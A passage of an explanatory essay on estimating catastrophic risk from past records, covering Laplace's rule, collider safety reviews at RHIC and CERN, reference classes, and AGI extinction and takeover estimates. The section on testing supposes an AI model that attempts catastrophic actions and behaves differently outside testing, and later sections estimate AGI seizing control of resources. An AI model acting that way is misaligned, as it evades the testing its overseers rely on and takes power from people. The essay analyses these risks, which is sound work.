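(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no disasters in 80 cases, this is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

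Laplace assumed that before we look at the record, every rate of disaster from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This is like choosing the rate by dropping a ball at random on a line. Each technology is another ball dropped on the line, and it causes a disaster if it lands to the left of the first one. After 80 technologies without a disaster, the first ball must be the leftmost of 81. The next technology causes a disaster only if its ball lands even further left, which would make it the leftmost of 82. Each of the 82 balls has the same chance of being leftmost, so the chance that the next technology causes a disaster is 1/82.

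The British statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a prior that gives the same answer however people express the unknown quantity. With such a prior, the estimate of the machine's reliability no longer depends on whether engineers think in years or in failures per year. Jeffreys's prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and after 80 cases without a disaster the estimated rate is 0.5/81, or about 0.6%.

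Both rules amount to adding imaginary cases to the real ones. Laplace adds two cases, one of them a disaster, and Jeffreys adds one case that counts as half a disaster. Someone with firmer opinions can add more:

| Imaginary cases | Imaginary disasters | Estimate before the record | Estimate after 80 cases without disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jeffreys) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 2 (Laplace) | 1 | 50% | 1.2% |
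| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0099% |

A person who initially puts the chance of disaster at one in ten thousand barely changes that estimate after a record without disaster. Two people who both start at 10% end up with very different estimates because one of them held the initial estimate more firmly.

Another method uses no prior and instead finds the rates that would make the record unlikely. If each technology has a chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of 80 in a row without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%. Statisticians approximate this 95% upper bound with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases and here gives 3.75%. The true rate could be anywhere below the bound, including zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

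The record is good evidence against high rates. If a typical technology had a 10% chance of ending humanity, we would see 80 harmless ones in a row only about 0.02% of the time. We would see them 45% of the time if the rate were 1%, and 99% of the time if it were 0.01%. The likelihood ratio between those last two rates is only 2.2, so the record is almost no help in choosing between them. Below about 4%, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The tournament medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, are both below that level.

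These calculations also assume that the next technology comes from the same pool as earlier ones. Pessimists about AI think it is unlike bicycles and penicillin, not that a typical invention has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so the record of 80 other inventions can't refute their view. After using his rule to work out the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, Laplace added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident. Knowing how something works can also make us less confident than the record alone would.

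Even taken at face value, Laplace's rule gives a 1.2% chance that the next technology causes extinction. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rule also gives roughly an even chance that at least one of the next 80 does.

### Seventy years without AGI

In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy applied the same method to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental task a person can. Holden Karnofsky took the figure of 8% by 2036 from Davidson's report. Davidson called his starting points semi-informative priors because they use a little information, such as how often ambitious research projects succeed, but ignore how close current systems seem to be.

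The simplest version treats each year since 1956 as one attempt. Laplace's rule would have given the first year a 50% chance of success, which is absurd for a project of this kind. Davidson thought that something between 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000 was reasonable, and often used 1 in 300. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is then:

1 / (n + 300)

In 2020, after 64 failures, this method gave a probability of about 4% by 2036, whereas Laplace's rule gave 20%. Davidson got higher figures when he counted attempts by the amount of research or computing power, because both were growing quickly. His 8% estimate combined several versions of the calculation.

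Six more years without AGI would lower the calendar version's figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. But anyone watching the technology has had reason to raise their estimate. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks between March and October 2026, yet in a count of failed years, 2026 has the same weight as 1974, when funding was drying up and little worked. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point before considering such evidence, and it was sensible for that purpose.

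A count of disasters leaves out near misses. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than eighty years, but that record is less reassuring given how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

A company can add to its product's record by testing before release, but the testing may take too long to show that the product is safe enough. Engineers tried this with the software that flies aircraft, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, they would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the testing would take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in 1993 that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate.

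They also ruled out calculating a system's reliability from separate tests of redundant programs. Suppose three teams each write a program that fails once in a thousand hours, and an aircraft crashes only if all three fail in the same hour. If the failures were independent, this would happen once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and showing that the failures were independent would take about as much testing as testing the whole system directly.

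Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. If all we know about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, it has about an even chance of running for the same period again. This matches Laplace's answer for the next 80 technologies. Better evidence has to come from knowing how the program works, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such knowledge could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

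Driverless cars are an easier case. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

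Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At more than two million miles a week, they were on course to pass the target of 275 million that year. But in January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If that death counts, the target rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the early miles are evidence about the current cars only if the changes made no important difference to safety.

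Waymo could build this record because a crash kills a few people at most, and because minor collisions are common enough to indicate early on how safe the cars are. A developer trying to show that an AI model attempts something catastrophic in fewer than one task in a million would need three million tasks without an attempt. The tasks would have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way outside testing. Even one in a million is a poor safety standard for a system that carries out a billion tasks a day, because it would allow about a thousand attempts daily.

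### Nobody observes their own extinction

Some philosophers and physicists think that a record of survival is even weaker evidence of safety than these calculations suggest. If any of the 80 technologies had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to compile the list, so any such list shows no extinctions. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that our survival doesn't seem to rule out even a universe in which something sterilises the typical region every 10,000 years, because Earth might have been very lucky and only people on lucky planets would be alive to consider the question.

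*Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended this argument to disasters that sometimes kill everyone. Suppose that in each long period a planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and that life survives such an eruption only 10% of the time. Of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption, and life survives on 50 of the other 500. Geologists on the 550 living planets will find evidence of an eruption on about 9% of them. The true rate was 50%, so the record seems to understate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

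Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that the geologists should correct for it, because the planet's survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels the bias. Suppose life on a planet has survived 22 periods, with two eruptions. Survival alone favours a true eruption rate of 9% over one of 50% by about 79,000 to 1. Given survival, finding as many as two eruptions favours the 50% rate by about 15 to 1. Together, the evidence still favours 9% by about 5,000 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses.

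Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched Earth and would have survived to see its destruction. She can treat the eruptions like coin tosses. A geologist on Earth knows the same history, and it would be strange for the two to disagree about volcanoes merely because the geologist could not have seen a different outcome. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* had also rejected the correction, though its author was very unsure.

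The remaining dispute is about how to reason from one's own existence. If someone first imagines not knowing who or when they are, learning their place in history might change the odds they assign to a catastrophe that affects how many people ever live. Thomas thinks we shouldn't have to resolve that puzzle before reasoning about chances in the ordinary way. This seems right, since otherwise we would have to resolve it before estimating a coin's bias whenever the toss affected how many people would be born.

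If Thomas is right, we can take the record of 80 technologies at face value. Its main weaknesses are then that it is short and may concern the wrong things. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is good evidence that natural extinction is rare, but it is little evidence about machines that nobody has built before.

### Cosmic rays and the Brookhaven collider

For one kind of new machine, nature has provided an enormous record. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York City, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together, and some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. The laboratory asked four physicists to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possibilities:

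- **A black hole** might form and swallow the planet.
- **Vacuum decay** might begin. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent collision could tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.
- **A strangelet** might appear. This is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb nucleus after nucleus until it had converted the whole Earth.

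Jaffe and colleagues thought that known physics made all three disaster scenarios extremely implausible. They also cited evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that constantly arrive from space. Over the Moon's lifetime, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying it. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. For vacuum decay, about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred naturally, which puts the chance that RHIC would cause it below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

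The comparison is less direct for strangelets. Gold nuclei are rare in cosmic rays. Debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon also moves fast and might break up before coming to rest, whereas a head-on collision between two beams can leave debris almost still. A second group of physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Dangerous strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode. Because astronomers see few exploding stars, the group could put an upper bound on the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, over RHIC's ten years.

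Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listed possible flaws in these arguments. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes one of these flaws. If strangelets lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made in a laboratory could destroy the Earth, but almost none of those made in space would last long enough to have a visible effect.

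Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, then asked how unlikely a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may go ahead, a question the reviewers had hardly considered. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) calculated that, with six billion people alive at the time, a 1 in 50 million chance of catastrophe amounted to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The weakest bound from the Moon's survival, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven physicists had described even weaker bounds as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, but he understood that the US government had partly relied on the original version when it let the experiment proceed.

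The Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Kent pointed out that the stated bounds correspond to one dangerous strangelet expected over the Moon's history, in which case the Moon would still have a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, bounds at the usual 95% confidence level must allow for three expected strangelets, so they are three times weaker.

Kent compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which were meant to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He was right if anyone took the resulting 120 deaths as a forecast, because the real risk could be zero even if the upper bound isn't, and Kent himself thought it was probably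 small or zero. But the physicists had said that the bound was reassuring by itself, and Kent showed that it wasn't, so the public still had to trust the theory.

### Black holes at CERN

That trust was harder to ask for once part of the theory had changed. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that two years later, two teams of theorists found that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European physics laboratory CERN was already building near Geneva, might make one under certain assumptions, such as extra dimensions of space. In a 2003 report, CERN replied that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most physicists expect but nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking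 radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned an argument that did not depend on it.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reports that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. That is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun has been through the equivalent of about a billion. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to fly straight through the Earth, while a slower one made in the LHC might stay. The review argues that electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Neutral ones would have stopped inside much denser objects, such as white dwarfs and neutron stars, and would have destroyed those quickly if they could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth. Astronomers can see that such stars survive for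 a very long time.

Johnson, a law professor, suspects that CERN reached its conclusion before looking for reasons. Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's own Theory Division. One of them, John Ellis, later said that there was no scientific motivation for such reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion". Independent experts were hard to find, since about half of the world's particle physicists did research at CERN. Johnson also noted that an assessment may be circular if it depends on the physics that the experiment is meant to investigate.

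People with a motive would keep their conclusion and change their reasons, but so would people who were right and found better reasons. We can try to tell them apart by checking whether the new argument depends on fewer doubtful assumptions than the old one. The 2008 argument depended on fewer, because it still worked if Hawking radiation did not exist. So the episode is good evidence that physicists were overconfident in 1999, and much weaker evidence that the LHC was dangerous. Both colliders then ran for years without a disaster, but someone who had put the risk at one in a million would have expected that too.

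Few other technologies have a natural record like that of colliders, since cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom used the late formation of the Earth to put the annual risk from colliders below 10⁻¹², but they warned that their limit doesn't apply to disasters that become possible only when people invent something new. Superintelligence has no comparable record, because nobody knows of a planet where it has already been developed.

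### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it means one in a billion if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

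Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The argument about exploding stars had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb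 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 2007 a magnet unit for the LHC blew apart in a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, an error that went unnoticed in four engineering reviews.

Ord and colleagues also count the selection effect as a flaw in the safety argument for RHIC, which had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the effect and corrected for it. If Thomas is right, the correction was unnecessary, but in either case some very careful people made a mistake about a safety argument.

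Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and disaster occurred would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume a number that low without an argument for it.

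This is the weakest part of their case. If an argument for safety is flawed, the chance of disaster is roughly what we thought it was before we heard the argument. A physicist might say that nearly all the ways the theory could be wrong would leave the Earth intact, and put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a billion. The formula then adds almost nothing. It does set a minimum, because a safety argument can't reduce the risk below the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is. If someone gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed can lower that to about 0.5% at best.

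Independent arguments can lower the minimum. If three arguments each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the detailed paper behind CERN's 2008 review for offering further arguments in case black holes turned out not to evaporate. But Kent noticed that the empirical bounds for strangelets also relied on theoretical assumptions, so one mistake in the theory might undermine both the theoretical and the empirical arguments.

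Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. If there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong, the one-in-a-billion report would still justify an estimate of about one in ten million.

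The possibility that an argument is flawed should also temper pessimistic conclusions. Suppose an argument concludes that superintelligence is 99.9% likely to be fatal, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, in which case we would put the risk at 10%. The overall risk is then about 82%. That is still dreadful, but the chance of survival is about 18%, rather than the 0.1% implied by the argument alone.

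### Warnings that came to nothing

The fears about colliders now belong to the record of warnings that did not come true, which many people take as a reason to ignore the next warning. Scott Alexander, who named the safe uncertainty fallacy, invented a story about this. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

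Some arithmetic shows why the patient's reasoning fails. Suppose there are nine possible doses, and the doctor thinks each has a 10% chance of being the lowest lethal one, which leaves a 10% chance that the drug is harmless. After three safe doses, the chance that the drug is harmless has risen from 10% to 14%, but so has the chance that the next dose is fatal. After eight safe doses, both are 50%.

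A different doctor might have said each time that the dose was 80% likely to be fatal. If a colleague had said 10%, three safe doses would be about 91 times as probable on the colleague's estimate, and the patient should stop listening to the doctor who said 80%. How much a safe outcome counts against a warning depends on how likely the person giving it said harm was at that step. Several AI models had already passed the computing limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, and no catastrophe followed. That would count heavily against someone who had predicted disaster at that level, but it counts only slightly against Scher and colleagues, who set the limit low as a precaution.

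A group's false alarms also affect how much we should learn from its next warning. Suppose a group warns about 90% of real dangers and 5% of harmless things. If a technology has a 1% chance of being dangerous, a warning from this group raises that chance to about 15%. If we then discover that the group warns about 45% of harmless things, the same warning raises it to only about 2%. A warning from a group that warned about everything would leave it at 1%. A long list of false alarms can therefore make a warning uninformative, but it can't lower the chance of danger below the original 1%.

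Most warnings about rare disasters should turn out to be false alarms. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%, people who judge the chance perfectly and warn at exactly that threshold will be wrong 49 times out of 50 on average. Ten false alarms in a row would be normal, and would discredit them only if they had claimed a chance much higher than 2%. A much longer run would also discredit them.

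People who cite false alarms rarely count them. Alexander coined the word "coffeepocalypse" for the argument that because people once feared coffee and were wrong, people who fear AI are wrong too. One example shows only that a warning can be mistaken, and there are opposite examples, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, where people worried too little. He found the same fault in a story told on his own side of the debate, that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. To learn anything from such stories, we would need a list of cases compiled without knowing how each turned out. Even the coffee example is doubtful, because coffee houses sometimes did breed revolution, as rulers had feared.

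A list of false alarms should also leave out disasters that people prevented and questions about danger that people raised and then answered. In the 1970s, for example, scientists warned that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and the worst of the predicted damage never occurred. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations gave convincing reasons to think it could not. According to an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the test if the chance had been more than three in a million. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about this number, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

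## Which past cases to take as comparable

The list of 80 technologies is evidence about AI only if AI belongs on it. Scott Alexander pointed to a different list, of intelligent species that replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests a much gloomier forecast. AI resembles the members of both lists, so we can't choose between them just by describing AI. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it arises in more ordinary cases too.

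### One patient, two statistics

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so his doctor could quote him a 90% chance that living there would help him or a 90% chance that it would harm him.

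In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which for Smith would be English people with tuberculosis. But a narrower class has fewer members. If six out of ten such patients improved in Madeira, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 26% to 88%, compared with 57% to 63% if 600 out of 1,000 improved. If the doctor keeps narrowing the class, eventually only Smith is left, and he has no record. A technology without precedent starts in that position. Anyone who wants a base rate for it has to widen the class, which can be done in many ways.

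Reichenbach thought that nobody could draw a conclusion from two conflicting classes without statistics for the people who belong to both. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable conclusion is often still possible. Suppose, for instance, that nationality and illness are unrelated among visitors who improve, and also among those who don't. Then:

odds for Smith = odds for tuberculosis patients × odds for the English / odds for all visitors

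The odds from the first two classes are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, which cancel out, so Smith's chance of improving depends on the rate among all visitors. It is 50% if half of them improve and 80% if only a fifth do. The conflict can be resolved, but only with a third class, here all visitors, and an assumption about how the first two are related, and people in the dispute over AI don't agree on the third class or the assumption.

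Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, though many philosophers think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. The principle of indifference has a version because it put the chance that a machine was unreliable at 1% or 51%, depending on how engineers described the same ignorance. Someone who treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief can choose any starting number, but if that number is meant to reflect experience, they have to decide which experience counts.

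### Whether cleverer species wipe out others

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the comparison with species. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on people, because people have better brains. If machines became much more intelligent than people, human survival would likewise depend on the machines. The argument is persuasive about who would have power, but it doesn't show how they would use it.

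Humans certainly did a great deal of damage to other species. About half of the world's species of large land mammals disappeared between roughly 50,000 and a few thousand years ago, as people spread across the planet. The climate was also changing, and researchers have long argued about which mattered more. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 study of comparisons for AI, Zach Freitas-Groff notes that the Americas and Australia lost 62–80% of their large animals, while Africa and Eurasia lost only 11–26%. People arrived suddenly in the Americas and Australia, but had evolved alongside the animals in Africa and Eurasia. Islands also provide good evidence of human impact. Ground sloths survived in Cuba and Hispaniola for thousands of years after they vanished from the mainland, until people arrived. New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moa, died out within about two centuries of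 the first settlers' arrival, and no major change in climate explains it.

Alexander's claim about early humans is weaker. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans moved into Europe. The newcomers probably contributed, but Neanderthal groups were also small and inbred, and the climate was unstable. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, so they may not have been less intelligent. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Other cases fit even less well. The last known *Homo erectus* lived in Java a little over 100,000 years ago, probably before modern humans got there. *Homo naledi*, with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, was living in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, long after much larger-brained humans had appeared.

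Other animals show no general pattern of intelligent newcomers wiping out their neighbours. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Some of the most destructive newcomers had no intelligence at all. Bacteria that released oxygen may have frozen the whole planet, and burrowing worms may have wiped out some of the earliest animals. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that one exceptionally capable species destroyed about half of the large mammals. That is alarming, but all those losses count as a single case.

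### Six kinds of comparison

Freitas-Groff, an economist, wanted to find out what a wider set of classes would imply about AGI more capable than people. For each class he estimated how often something comparable to extinction had happened, or how large a share of resources the newcomer had taken. He made estimates for the first ten years, the first fifty years and the whole life of the technology. These are his averages for fifty years:

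| Comparison | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Resources or influence, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% | |
| Governments and companies | | | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 31% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% | |

**Newly dominant species.** The highest figure here, 67%, is the share of large-animal genera that died out after humans arrived. For species, the share is 50%. To estimate the effect of an average clever species, Freitas-Groff divided by the number of species that might count. Only one of the eight living great ape species has caused mass extinctions, so 50% becomes 6.3%. Dividing by all 450 primates gives 0.1%. The choice of divisor affects the estimate more than the fossil evidence does, and the larger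 divisor is hard to defend because it treats primates such as lemurs as comparable to a machine that is by definition more capable than people. He also included mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6%, while new herbivores didn't raise it at all.

One class of comparable cases is **known extinction threats**, such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases, for which there are estimates with some empirical basis. The highest estimate is about 0.06% over fifty years, for bioterrorism. Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably gives too low a figure for AI, because a system with goals, unlike an asteroid, might pursue the survivors.

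**Governments and companies** combine many minds, so in some sense they are already more intelligent than any person. He used them only to estimate control of resources, and the results depend on the measure. Governments own about 9% of the world's assets, and US government spending equals 44% of the country's output. But 99.9% of people are citizens of some state.

Freitas-Groff counted the earlier inventions that an observer might have feared would end humanity, and found between about 7 and 81, depending on the definition. With Jeffreys's prior, the estimated chance that the next such invention will end humanity is 6.3% for the lowest count and 0.6% for the highest. He regards these figures as upper limits because they ignore everything else we know about human survival.

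In a public database of AI incidents, Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen in which AI systems had killed people. He fitted several statistical curves to the number of victims per incident and extrapolated to eight billion victims. None of the curves fitted well, and he warns readers not to trust the result. The data also predate the agents that now do hours of research without help. His 31% figure for AI's share of the economy also deserves little weight, because it is lower than every individual estimate he lists.

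**Product defects.** Manufacturers or regulators recall more than half of car models within fifty years, while the chance that a defect in a portion of meat will kill someone is about 2 in 10 billion. It is unclear whether a faulty AI system would be more like the cars or the meat.

The arithmetic means are fairly close, at 3.9% for the inventions and 6.7% for the species, although the two groups are supposed to give opposite answers. The species figure comes from actual extinctions, while the figure for inventions comes mostly from the prior, as the estimates from the 80 technologies did.

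### Why the result runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff concludes that a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 could be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean across the reference classes is about 4% and the geometric mean is about 0.03%, so the choice of mean changes the estimate by a factor of more than a hundred.

Tiny numbers pull the geometric mean down, as in the example of the optimist and the pessimist. One of the 16 yearly estimates for known threats is the chance that empty space will collapse, which one source puts at no more than 10⁻⁶⁶⁰. If all 16 counted equally, that number alone would pull their geometric mean below 10⁻⁴⁰. Freitas-Groff avoided this by replacing zeros, including values so small that the spreadsheet treated them as zero, with the next lowest value. This is a sensible fix, but a method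 that needs it is a poor way to combine estimates from cases as different as asteroids and mammoths.

The result also depends on how the classes are weighted. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to species, then to known threats, and much less to the others. If we use only species and known threats, and give species a quarter of the weight, the arithmetic mean is 1.7% and the geometric mean is 0.002%. If species get three-quarters, the means are 5% and 0.09%. This change triples the arithmetic mean and multiplies the geometric mean by almost 40. Freitas-Groff set the weights by judgement and invited readers to change them.

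The range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 contains all three thresholds from the earlier example of precautions (0.5% for reporting, 2% for testing and 12.5% for a ban), so someone who accepts the whole range still can't tell whether the risk passes any of them. Still, a forecast of near-certain doom is far higher than any of these classes supports, so it needs strong arguments of its own. And even if the low end is about right, the risk is too large to dismiss as a case of Pascal's argument.

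### Why losing control looks likelier than dying out

Freitas-Groff was surprised by how much likelier AGI control of resources looked than extinction. His mean estimates of the share of resources AGI would control are 16% and 26%, with a range from 5% to 60%. Control looks likelier partly because extinction requires every member of a species to die, while a newcomer can take most of a species' resources and leave some members alive. People use about half of the world's land, and monitored populations of wild animals have shrunk by an average of 69% since 1970, but most of those species still exist, as do gorillas. Several inventions have also transformed society without killing everyone.

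These percentages measure different things, though. When a government spends 44% of national output, the spending is nearly certain and mostly has its citizens' consent, which is very different from a 44% chance of a coup. The figure for inventions is the chance that one transforms the world. AI could also manage a large part of the economy on people's instructions, so 16–26% is better read as a rough guess about AI's influence than as the chance that people lose control. The estimate is still a good reason to try to prevent outcomes other than extinction, because people could survive but be as powerless as gorillas.

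### The case for starting with base rates

The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* distinguishes two ways of forecasting. The inside view starts from the details of the problem, and the outside view starts from how similar situations turned out. Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) excerpts an interview in which the psychologist explained where the idea came from. In the 1970s he was working with a team in Israel on a school course about judgement. He asked everyone to guess how long it would take, and the answers were all around two years. He then asked the team's expert on school courses how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this when he also guessed about two years, and the team ended up taking eight.

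In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that people are strongly inclined to treat important decisions as unique, even when they have information about similar ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it. He applies this even to events that seem unprecedented. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

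There is good evidence that this approach works for tasks that people repeat. Superintelligence is very different from those tasks, and people have argued for more than twenty years about whether the method still applies to it.

### Reference class tennis

In the mailing-list exchange *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what answer they want. The economist Robin Hanson (2005), replying under the same title, proposed collecting predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and checking how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it.

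Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepted that the method works for homework. Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished one day early, as they had in the past. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and others expected to finish four days before, but both groups finished about three days before. In such cases, the new task closely resembles many past ones.

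Yudkowsky found that people compared AI with different sets of past cases. One writer had compared the idea of an intelligence explosion with religious prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson had compared it with the arrival of farming and industry. The human population doubled every 230,000 years or so among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years, so he extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, after which anyone who had expected business as usual would have looked foolish. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to say afterwards that it was like one of these cases.

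Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and to make only weak, vague predictions. Hanson replied in the comments that concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" also leave out details, and that people should check how well arguments using them have done in the past. This demand is fair, because physicists had causal reasons in 1999 for saying that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, and had to revise them two years later. Vague predictions also do little to help someone who has to decide whether a risk is above 2%.

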